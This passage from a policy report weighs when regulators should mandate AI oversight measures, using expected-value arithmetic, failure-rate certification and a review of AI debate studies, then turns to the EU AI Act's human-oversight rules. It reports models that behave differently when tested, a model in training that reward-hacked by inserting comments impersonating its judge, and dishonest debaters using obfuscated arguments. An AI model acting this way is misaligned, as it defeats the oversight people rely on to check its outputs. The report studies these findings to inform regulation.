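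Support for this kind of rule now extends well beyond the two camps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises where AI researchers from around the world agree, recommends that policymakers increase transparency and set up reporting arrangements that produce evidence from the leading developers.

### Forecasts as evidence

After his veto, Newsom asked three scholars to lead a study of how California should regulate AI. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept observed harms as evidence, along with historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests, in which researchers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

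They also argue that early decisions are hard to revise. The internet's designers built its first protocols for a small community of trusted users, and the resulting security weaknesses persisted after millions of strangers joined. This is an argument for acting early, but early regulatory decisions are hard to revise too. An oversight architecture that becomes standard across the industry would be about as hard to replace as an early internet protocol.

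The Stern Review, a study of climate change for the British government, argued for acting on a forecast. It estimated that inaction could cost the equivalent of 5% of world output a year, and up to 20% with wider damage included, while cutting emissions would cost about 1%. If successful cuts prevented all of the damage, paying 1% to avoid a 5% loss would be worthwhile on average as long as the chance of success was above 20%. With a 20% loss, a chance above 5% would be enough. AI regulators have no comparable estimates, but by the same arithmetic, if the harm is large enough compared with the cost, they could reasonably adopt a remedy that will probably fail.

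The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which takes no side on policy, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report. According to the report, there is still limited evidence that existing ways of managing AI risk work in the real world, which is a reason for caution about mandating current practice. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but these typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike those in aviation or nuclear power. There is also no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

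A scientific panel on AI set up by the United Nations reached a similar view in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that clear evidence may arrive too late to use. Neither body explains how a regulator should choose when it is uncertain about both the harm and the remedy.

### Putting numbers on the choice

An expected-value calculation can help. It multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. Suppose, for illustration, that an oversight requirement costs providers €30 million a year. It prevents €100 million of harm a year if it works and none if it doesn't. The regulator puts the chance that it works at 40% and looks ten years ahead, without discounting. It could also run a one-year trial for €5 million to find out whether the requirement works.

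| Option | Calculation (€ million) | Expected value (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Require it for good | 10 × (0.4 × 100 − 30) | 100 |
| Try it for a year, then require it only if it works | −5 + 0.4 × 9 × (100 − 30) | 247 |
| Require it now, and repeal it after a year if it fails | (0.4 × 100 − 30) + 0.4 × 9 × (100 − 30) | 262 |

Requiring the measure permanently is better than not requiring it, because its average benefit of €40 million a year exceeds its cost of €30 million. But in six cases out of ten, providers pay for ten years and get no benefit. The trial gives up the first year of protection but avoids all ten years of wasted spending if the measure doesn't work. Requiring the measure at once, with certain repeal if it fails, does slightly better than the trial. It yields an average of €10 million in the first year and saves the €5 million cost of the trial,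 so it comes out €15 million ahead.

That lead depends on the repeal. Let *q* be the chance that a failed rule stays in force anyway. The rule has a 60% chance of failing, and a failed rule that survives wastes €30 million in each of the nine remaining years, so the expected loss is

0.6 × 9 × 30 × *q* = 162*q* million euros.

The trial is the better choice once this loss exceeds €15 million, which happens when *q* is above about 9%. A regulator that wants to require the measure now must therefore be more than 90% sure that it would recognise a failure within a year and repeal the rule. Few regulators could honestly claim that much confidence, since the EU needed eight months just to postpone duties that hadn't yet started to apply.

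The result changes if a working requirement prevents more harm. At €300 million a year, the requirement's expected net gain in the first year is €90 million. Requiring it now is €95 million better than the trial, before allowing for a failed repeal, and the break-even value of *q* rises to about 59%. Above roughly €468 million a year, requiring it now is better even if the regulator could never repeal it. Below €62.5 million a year, the trial is better even if repeal is certain.

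In general, with *p* for the chance that the measure works, *B* for its yearly benefit, *C* for its yearly cost, *T* for the cost of the trial and *N* for the number of years, the break-even chance is

*q*\* = (*pB* − *C* + *T*) / [(1 − *p*)(*N* − 1)*C*].

The fraction's numerator is what a regulator loses by spending a year on the trial, and its denominator is what a useless rule would cost if it stayed in force. A more serious harm increases the numerator but not the denominator, so it justifies earlier action.

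The estimate of *p* is usually the weakest. With the original benefit of €100 million, a regulator who thinks the measure has a 70% chance of working would break even at a *q* of about 56%, while one who thinks the chance is below 25% should always choose the trial. Two officials who agree on every other figure could therefore reach opposite decisions, so a regulator should publish its estimate of *p* and the reasons for it.

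If the regulator neither requires the measure nor tests it, each year of waiting costs an expected €28 million, which is 40% of the €70 million that a working requirement would yield. The trial is worth running as long as the measure has more than about a 0.8% chance of working. Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right in this example. A rule that is hard to reverse does call for a test first, but a high standard of evidence doesn't justify leaving the measure untested.

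### When the assumptions fail

The example assumes a perfect trial, which never rejects a measure that works or passes one that doesn't. It also assumes that the regulator would learn as much, and as quickly, from a mandate as from a trial. Neither assumption is likely to hold. The table shows how far the break-even chance moves as the assumptions change. The yearly benefit is €100 million unless stated otherwise.

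| Assumption | The trial wins once a failed rule's chance of surviving exceeds |
|---|---|
| Original example | 9% |
| Yearly benefit of €300 million | 59% |
| Learning takes three years either way, and the trial costs €5 million a year | 36% |
| Trial and mandate are equally fallible: each misses 20% of working measures and passes 10% of useless ones | 16% |
| The trial is that fallible, but a mandate reveals the truth | 50% |
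| Providers also spend more than €25 million on set-up that they can't recover | 0% (the trial always wins) |

For AI, it is realistic to assume that trials are fallible. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how systems behave in tests before release and how they behave in use. In one study they cite, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models, but scored about the same on standard tests. The errors included endorsing conspiracy theories and giving unsafe medical advice. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently. An oversight architecture could pass a trial on such a model and then miss the behaviour it was meant to catch.

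This favours learning from real use only if a mandate would teach the regulator more than a trial, which is doubtful when the mandate covers everyone at once. If the regulator would notice only half of the failures, *q* is at least 50%, even if every failure it notices leads to repeal. Requiring the measure now would then be worth at most €181 million, against €247 million for the trial. With the €300 million benefit, requiring it now would still be worth slightly more, at €981 million against €967 million.

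Reporting duties are valuable here because they make a substantive rule less dangerous to adopt. Suppose that incident reports and independent checks cut the chance of a failed rule surviving from 60% to 10%. In the original example, that reduction is worth €81 million over the decade, before deducting the cost of the reports. Casper and colleagues' process requirements can therefore pay for themselves even if they never prevent an accident directly.

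Set-up costs, however, favor running a trial before imposing a mandate. A provider that rebuilds its software and trains new judges can't recover that money if the rule is repealed. Under a mandate, providers pay the full cost even if the measure fails, while a trial limits full-scale spending to measures that work. This matters more for a large architecture such as universal debate than for a logging duty. A "highly committal" rule can therefore be defined as one that is expensive to start and unlikely to be repealed if it fails.

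An average can also hide the kind of harm at stake. A guaranteed loss of €100 million a year and a 1% yearly chance of a €10 billion disaster have the same average cost, but a regulator may reasonably pay more to avoid the disaster, especially if it would kill people or couldn't be undone. Precaution is a reason to give some losses extra weight, but not to raise *p*.

### Fixing an acceptable failure rate

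So far this report has treated the requirement as either working or failing, but safety engineers usually ask how often a system fails. In aviation, a function as critical as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour of operation. AI laws contain no such figure. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that governments set one in two stages.

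In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest failure probability it will accept, *δ*, and the range of conditions in which that limit applies, such as how much glare or lens damage a car's camera must handle. Levy and Perl treat the choice of *δ* as a value judgment, like setting a speed limit at which society tolerates a certain number of accidents. Engineers can't derive *δ* from the system, and companies shouldn't choose it for themselves.

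In the second stage, a statistical test checks whether the system meets that limit. The tester takes an input that the system classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and generates many slightly altered copies within the agreed range. For each copy, the tester records the system's confidence in its strongest wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, sometimes after a mathematical transformation, the tester can use the curve to calculate the probability that confidence in a wrong answer will exceed a set level. The tester repeats this for a random sample of photographs, averages the results, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error. The system passes if the resulting upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than *δ*.

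The procedure is attractive because the tester doesn't need access to the system's internals and a sceptic can repeat the test against the same published limit. The authority also has to state publicly how many failures it will accept, which it can easily avoid when a law requires only "appropriate" oversight.

The evidence for the statistical method is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method is accurate enough for aviation's limit of one in a billion. On small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where researchers could calculate the exact answer, the estimates were off by less than 1%. In a test with misspelled text on a language model, the estimate was off by 0.17 percentage points. That error is small for an estimate of about 94%, but it is 1.7 million times as large as aviation's limit. Levy and Perl use an automatic emergency brake as a worked example and leave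 certifying a real system to future work.

The method has other acknowledged limits. When a language model is given text with typing errors, the scores often don't follow a bell curve, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. Random sampling can miss a rare but disastrous weakness. The certificate doesn't cover conditions outside the agreed range or deliberate attacks. The method is also harder to apply to oversight, because it uses confidence scores from a neural network, which a recruiter judging a debate doesn't produce. A regulator that wanted a failure limit for the whole arrangement of people and software would have to count failures instead.

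### How many trials the number demands

Counting is simple, and it shows what a limit costs to verify. If a system fails with probability *δ* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *δ*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *δ*, a tester needs that chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − *δ*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*δ*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. The next table applies the rule to the hypothetical debate proposal, using the earlier invented figure of 27 staff minutes per decision.

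| Acceptable failure rate | Trials with no failures | Staff hours for debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 135 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,350 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 13,500 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1.35 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1.35 billion |

A single company could check the first two limits. Checking the third would take about eight people working for a year, and the fourth about 800. Human judges could not check the last. Levy and Perl's formula requires even more samples. To estimate a failure rate to within one in a billion at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, about 500 million times the number needed if none of the samples fails.

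Even with this many trials, a good system can easily fail the test. An arrangement that is twice as safe as the limit requires has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3/*δ* trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, an arrangement would have to be nearly 60 times as safe as the limit requires. The authority can allow one failure, but then it needs about 4.7/*δ* trials for the same confidence.

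The trials must also be independent, and decisions by the same person are not. Suppose 30 recruiters judge 100 debates each, and a recruiter who makes one mistake is somewhat more likely to make another, with a correlation of 0.05. Statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05, or 5.95, so the 3,000 debates count as only about 500 independent ones. With no failures, they would support a failure-rate limit of roughly 1 in 170 instead of 1 in 1,000. If every recruiter reads arguments from the same pair of AI systems, the debates could count as even fewer, since a blind spot shared by the two systems would affect all the recruiters.

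The authority first has to define what counts as a failure. In the earlier invented example, recruiters using debate still decided 24 applications in 100 wrongly, so a limit of 1 wrong decision in 100 would rule out debate and every alternative. The authority could choose a narrower failure, such as rejecting an applicant on an unlawful ground. Someone would then have to determine whether the rejection was lawful in each of the 300 or 3,000 cases, using a method more reliable than the debate itself.

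## Testing a claimed gain: the case of AI debate

A regulator can rarely run thousands of trials itself. More often it receives a published study from people who believe in the architecture, and its staff must work out how much the study supports. They can do so with seven questions:

1. What exactly do the researchers claim?
2. Against which baseline did they measure the gain?
3. How large is the gain, and how precisely did they measure it?
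4. Have other people found it too?
5. Which part of the architecture produces it?
6. Does it hold with stronger AI systems and on real tasks?
7. Who ran the study, and who paid for it?

The order saves work. The size of a gain doesn't matter if the researchers' claim has little to do with the proposed rule, and nobody needs to replicate a gain over the wrong baseline. AI debate is a good case to practise on because researchers have tested it repeatedly, with mixed results. Anyone who wanted a regulator to adopt the hypothetical debate mandate would have to rely on these experiments.

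### How debate should help a judge

Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable AI systems argue before a human judge. Each attacks the weakest step in its opponent's argument, and the opponent has to defend that step with narrower claims, until the dispute comes down to something the judge can check. A person who couldn't audit a large financial model might still be able to check whether one cell contains the right number. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, so that honesty is the best strategy for winning.

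In 2020 another researcher, Barnes, identified a serious obstacle called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can sometimes make an argument that its opponent can't refute efficiently, for example because the error could be in any of a thousand steps. Theorists have since worked on debate rules that prevent this. Other researchers have tested whether debate helps existing judges and AI models.

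### When the judge can't see the evidence

Supporters would probably first cite *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two AI models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it over three rounds. The judge read their arguments but not the story. A software tool marked each quotation that matched the text, and the judge was to trust only those. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

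| What the judge had | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | 89% (from an earlier study) | 92.5% |

The human figures come from 21 trained judges, who made 953 decisions in the test phase. For these judges, debate was 28 points better than no help and no better than reading the story. It was 10 points better than consultancy, a statistically detectable lead. A recruiter can open the applicant's file, so the last row, for reading the story, is the closest to the hypothetical proposal. Debate's gains over no help and consultancy would matter more for a reviewer facing ten thousand pages that nobody has time to read.

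Khan and colleagues also tested the title's claim about persuasiveness by having the models write several versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did, apparently because the extra skill helped consultants most when they were defending a wrong answer. This is an advantage for debate, since AI systems are likely to become more persuasive. But it depends on the quotation tool. Khan and colleagues concede that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't find out. Software can check a quotation from a CV, but not a prediction that an applicant will leave within a year.

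### When the judge can see it

Five months later, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried debate on a wider range of problems in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Stronger AI models debated and, in most cases, weaker ones judged. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat the unaided judge when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, except with the weakest judge.

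On tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate's advantage over the unaided judge mostly disappeared. Of the two judges that best represented a weaker overseer, one gained a little and the other showed no statistically detectable gain. The weakest judge and a judge that was the same model as the debaters both did better without the debate.

Debate can therefore beat consultancy and still be no better than letting the judge decide unaided. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy, which supports using consultancy as the baseline for the hiring proposal. In most experiments, however, researchers assign the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time. Commercial software is usually right more often than that. When Kenton and colleagues checked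 which answer the consultant would have chosen itself, it was correct on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating a lone consultant who argues the wrong side half the time, the usual comparison, only shows that hearing both sides is better than sometimes hearing only the wrong one. They also warn against relying on the judge's overall accuracy, because a judge who always believes a very accurate system will outscore almost any oversight method while providing no oversight. Their own measure is how much more a judge rewards a system for arguing the truth than for arguing a falsehood. Debate scored best on this measure in a small demonstration with 100 school mathematics problems and one judge model.

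An assessor should therefore ask for two results, one for cases in which the software was right and one for cases in which it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues separated them. When the AI system could argue for its own preferred answer, judges in a consultancy believed it about equally often whether or not it was right. With an opponent present, judges caught many more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct answers. If the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and debate raises the judge's accuracy by *a* points in those cases and lowers it by *b* points in the others, the overall gain is

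*ea* − (1 − *e*)*b*.

Suppose *a* is 30 points and *b* is 3. Debate then adds about 7 points when the software is wrong 30% of the time, but 0.3 points when it is wrong 10% of the time. A mandate for all high-risk systems would cover both kinds of software.

People show a similar pattern. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 192 participants and an AI model that was right on 75% of the questions. Showing participants the model's arguments for both answers improved their accuracy where the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

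### When the overseen system gets stronger

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system and rates both on the Elo scale. In chess, a player rated 400 Elo points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. Engels estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability if trusted models supervised slightly stronger ones, which then supervised the next. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% for a wargame. All four rates fell as the overseen system became stronger, which matters because a rule may stay in force for a decade while providers replace their models every few months.

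Debate did much better than the other three, so a regulator choosing among the four would have a reason to prefer it, but it still failed in almost half of the cases. These estimates come from a mathematical model fitted to games between AI systems, so they can't predict a recruiter's error rate, but they suggest that a gain measured on this year's software may shrink. Khan and colleagues found that better debaters made judges more accurate, and Kenton and colleagues found a smaller gain, but in both experiments the two debaters were equally strong. That would no longer be true if a provider upgraded its hiring software and kept an old model as the opponent.

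### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (May 2026) looked for the condition that determines whether debate succeeds or fails. They changed the rules so that no model had to defend an answer it believed was false. One AI model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. A critic running on the same model then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was a consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. All participants saw the whole problem. The study used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, with automatic checks to establish which solutions were correct.

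They scored the judges by macro-F1. For each type of solution, correct and incorrect, the F1 score combines precision (how many of the judge's verdicts of that type were right) with recall (how many solutions of that type the judge identified):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, and it penalises a judge that approves everything. If 70% of the solutions were correct, such a judge would be 70% accurate but would score only 41% on macro-F1, because it would never identify an incorrect solution.

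| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy in points (95% interval) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82%, 31% |
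| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped with three pairings and made no detectable difference with two. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge simpler instructions, so they report a range of 7 to 16 points. Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

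For a pairing to succeed, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objection. The first condition held only in the three successful pairings. In a review of transcripts, the judges in the two unsuccessful pairings did their own checking less often once a critic had spoken and tended to cite its disagreement as evidence in itself, as a tired recruiter could easily do.

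Elasky and colleagues also replaced the judge in the first pairing with a model as strong as the debaters. The consultancy score rose from 69% to 81%, most of the gain that debate had provided, while the debate score stayed near 83%. Debate's lead therefore shrank from 14 points to about 3. They describe the condition as a hypothesis that fits their five pairings, "not a law established at scale". Five pairings is a small sample, and the successful ones were also the most capable, so general ability could explain part of their success.

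### Which part does the work

An ablation removes one component of a system and measures how much performance drops. It is the best protection against requiring expensive components that contribute nothing. Khan and colleagues let human judges question the debaters, and accuracy didn't change. Kenton and colleagues cut the debate from three rounds to one and found no significant difference.

Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, leaving the proposer's solution and the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, the judges reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. One independent critique therefore gave most of the benefit with less computation. The critic's independence matters, because adding a second consultant as an extra advocate on the programming problems gave the stronger judge no detectable gain and made the weaker one worse.

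This weakens the case for the hypothetical mandate, which would require a full exchange. If a single critique works as well and takes less of the recruiter's time, the EU's necessity test would rule out requiring a debate. Supporters could reply that rebuttals matter more when the judges are people or when the critic is dishonest, but they would need an experiment to show it.

### Newer results in debate's favour

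The best recent evidence on human judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as whether supersonic airliners ever flew commercially. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of a strong AI model, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

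The debate group gained 16 points, but it started below the 50% that guessing would produce, which left more room to improve. The percentages imply 92 people in that group and 80 in the consultancy group. With so few people, the 95% interval for the debate group's final score runs from about 47% to 68%, and the interval for its 9-point lead over consultancy runs from −6 to +24. The experiment shows that debate moved people toward the correct answer, but not that it beats consultancy by a useful margin.

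Weaker AI judges gave mixed results. With no beliefs planted beforehand, one commercial model improved from 85% to 90%, but a small open model dropped from 72% to 48%. A regulator should therefore be wary of replacing the human judge with a cheap model.

Debate may also need its adversarial format to give truth an advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people talked to one AI system at a time, those who weren't confident beforehand were as easily persuaded of false claims as of true ones. The debates run by Khan and colleagues suggest that an opponent could in principle correct this.

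Other researchers use debate to train models. In ordinary training with AI feedback, one model judges another's answers, and the model being trained gradually learns to please the judge without being right, which is known as reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model started inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the training used an answer key.

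This is good evidence for a developer choosing a training method, but the hiring proposal raises a different question. The experiment also required a word limit on the critic, because in early trials without one the critic almost always won by writing at length. When the researchers weakened the judge, another round of rebuttal helped, which is the main evidence so far that longer debates are sometimes worthwhile.

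*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) made progress on obfuscated arguments. It presents a debate in which one system, Alice, divides her claim into smaller claims and the other, Bob, picks one to challenge. Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it, and she says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so she is wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from her two-thirds, his chance of catching an error is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or one in four.

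If Alice had claimed support from 50 papers out of 99, a single error could reverse the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new rules let him win by showing that her argument is this fragile. If he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at each level, and the debate goes three levels deep, he catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. Repeating the debate about 190 times would give him a 95% chance of catching it, whereas checking everything could mean examining 99³ claims, almost a million.

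Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. This guarantee holds for each question it covers, whereas an earlier protocol guaranteed honesty only on average. It covers only questions that can be divided into smaller ones without becoming fragile, so it probably doesn't cover a close choice between two applicants. The proof also assumes that debaters can consult human judgment but not analyse it, and Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better under that assumption.

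### Debate without a judge

Engineers also use "debate" for a method in which several AI models read each other's answers, revise their own and vote. There is no judge, and no model is assigned to oppose the others. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared this method with isolated self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer without seeing anyone else's. For teams of identical small models, self-correction gave more accuracy for the money. Models in the teams adopted the majority answer up to 85.5% of the time, and the final vote sometimes discarded correct answers that a member had produced.

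*From Debate to Decision* (2026) reports that this kind of discussion does improve accuracy, but that the models can also agree unanimously on a wrong answer. The disagreement between studies may result from which models the researchers used and how they organised the discussion. Neither result is evidence for or against debate before a judge. A provider could install five copies of one model and call the arrangement a debate, but this would be quite different from what Khan and colleagues tested, so a rule would have to define "debate".

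The effect of adding a reviewer also depends on its authority. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) describes an experiment in which one AI model proposed a decision and another could replace it. On one set of tasks, the reviewer replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones, and a second model in the same role did the same to 85. When the reviewer could replace a proposal only by documenting a specific rule violation, every correct proposal was kept, but the reviewer could no longer improve mediocre proposals that broke no rules. Both models were small, but the experiment shows why a debate mandate should specify what happens after the judge disagrees with the software.

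### What a small gain costs to establish

A study can miss a real gain because it has too few cases. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real gain of a given size the study's power, and usually aim for 80%. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracy rates. The difference is squared, so halving the gain roughly quadruples the work. The staff hours below use the earlier invented figures of 27 minutes per debate and 15 per consultancy.

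| Accuracy under consultancy and debate | Cases per group | Staff hours for both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 200 | 140 |
| 80% and 85% | 900 | 630 |
| 80% and 82% | 6,000 | 4,200 |
| 80% and 81% | 25,000 | 17,500 |

One company could detect a ten-point gain in a few weeks. Detecting a two-point gain would take more than two people a full year, before accounting for the correlation between decisions by the same recruiter. Detecting the hypothetical one-point lead of universal over selective debate would take about 29,000 applications per arrangement. The 14,000 given earlier would detect it only about half the time.

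Researchers need fewer cases if they test the same ones under both arrangements. Elasky and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand programming problems and could reliably detect gains of about 3 to 5 points, so they may have missed a smaller benefit in their two unsuccessful pairings. Human judges remember cases they have already seen, so a trial with recruiters would need different people for each arrangement and would lose some of this advantage.

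If a study with 200 cases per group finds no gain, a gain of ten points is unlikely but a gain of two remains possible. Supporters of a mandate can therefore always say that the study was too small. To answer this, the regulator should decide before the study the smallest gain that would justify the burden, and then ask for a study large enough to detect it.

### Who found it, and who paid

The gain with hidden evidence is the best replicated. Kenton and colleagues found it on further reading tasks with other AI models, and Fleming reproduced it in a small course project without selecting the most persuasive arguments. Support for the gain with visible evidence comes mainly from three pairings that one team tested with AI judges. For human judges, the main evidence is the 2024 experiment, in which trained annotators couldn't see the story, and the 2026 experiment, in which people recruited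 online judged subjects they knew little about.

The studies are less independent of one another than their number suggests. Khan's team included researchers from Anthropic, which also contributed funding, and Google DeepMind staff ran both experiments led by Kenton. Both companies sell AI models and would gain customers from a rule that required several model calls per decision. One DeepMind researcher, Jonah Brown-Cohen, also co-wrote the October theory paper. Elasky and Nakasako work at Palaestra Research, with support from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Carro's team comes mostly from universities, many of them in Argentina.

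None of this discredits the findings. The DeepMind team published weak results for a method its colleagues had developed, which is a sign of good faith, and several of the teams released their code. But a regulator should want at least one trial by people with no stake in debate, on a task its supporters didn't choose.

### What a standards body could say about the proposal

A standards body could responsibly say that debate helps judges who can't examine the evidence themselves, as long as software verifies the quotations. It could add that an independent critic has helped AI judges on programming and logic problems when the critic was more capable than the judge and the judge checked its objections. It could also say that a single critique has so far done about as well as a full debate.

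The body could not say that debate improves recruiters' decisions. The experiments used questions with known answers, and the judges were paid participants whose decisions affected no one else. Hiring decisions have no known correct answer, and two experienced recruiters may disagree about the same applicant. The body would have no basis for writing universal debate into the standard on human oversight, although it could publish the method in a less binding form.

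It could also describe the trial that would change its mind. The trial would randomly assign realistic applications, some with errors that the researchers had planted in the software's recommendation, to a single recruiter, two recruiters, a consultancy, a single critique or a full debate. Detecting a rise from 80% to 85% would take about 900 applications under each arrangement. Before running the trial, a provider could check with little effort whether its critic spots planted errors better than its recruiters do, and whether the recruiters open the file when the critic objects. If either answer is no, the results from Elasky and colleagues suggest that the provider should fix that problem first.

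## Human oversight: required by law before it was shown to work

The trial that could settle the case for AI debate would also test a simpler arrangement, in which one recruiter reviews the software's recommendation. EU law already requires something close to this for high-risk systems, but legislators adopted the requirement without such a trial. Much of the best evidence on how well people catch an AI system's mistakes appeared after the European Commission drafted the rule.

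### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the full text. The stated aim is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", especially those that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and cybersecurity. Oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Providers can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to put in place, or do both.

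The article then lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to notice malfunctions, and to interpret its output correctly. They must be free to ignore or reverse any output, and able to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias.

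Psychologists have long studied automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that, to their knowledge, no EU provision before the Act explicitly named a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one the Act names, although other biases presumably affect reviewers too. The Act requires that reviewers be enabled to remain aware of the bias, which may be a weaker requirement than it seems. A reviewer can know that people tend to trust software too much and still do so, and a provider could argue that a paragraph in the user manual is enough to make reviewers aware.

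The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking a wanted person out of camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about 4% of the time. But they look at the same blurred image, and both know that the software has proposed a match. If *p* is each person's error rate and *ρ* the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

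*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 12%, so the second person removes less than half of the errors. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In those areas, a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

Article 14 is among the duties that the EU postponed, so providers don't yet have to comply with it.

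### What the drafters could have known

The Commission's draft of the Act, published on 21 April 2021, already mentioned automation bias. It described the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, as "strictly necessary" to reduce the risks. In EU law a measure can't be necessary unless it is suitable, so the claim depended on human oversight working.

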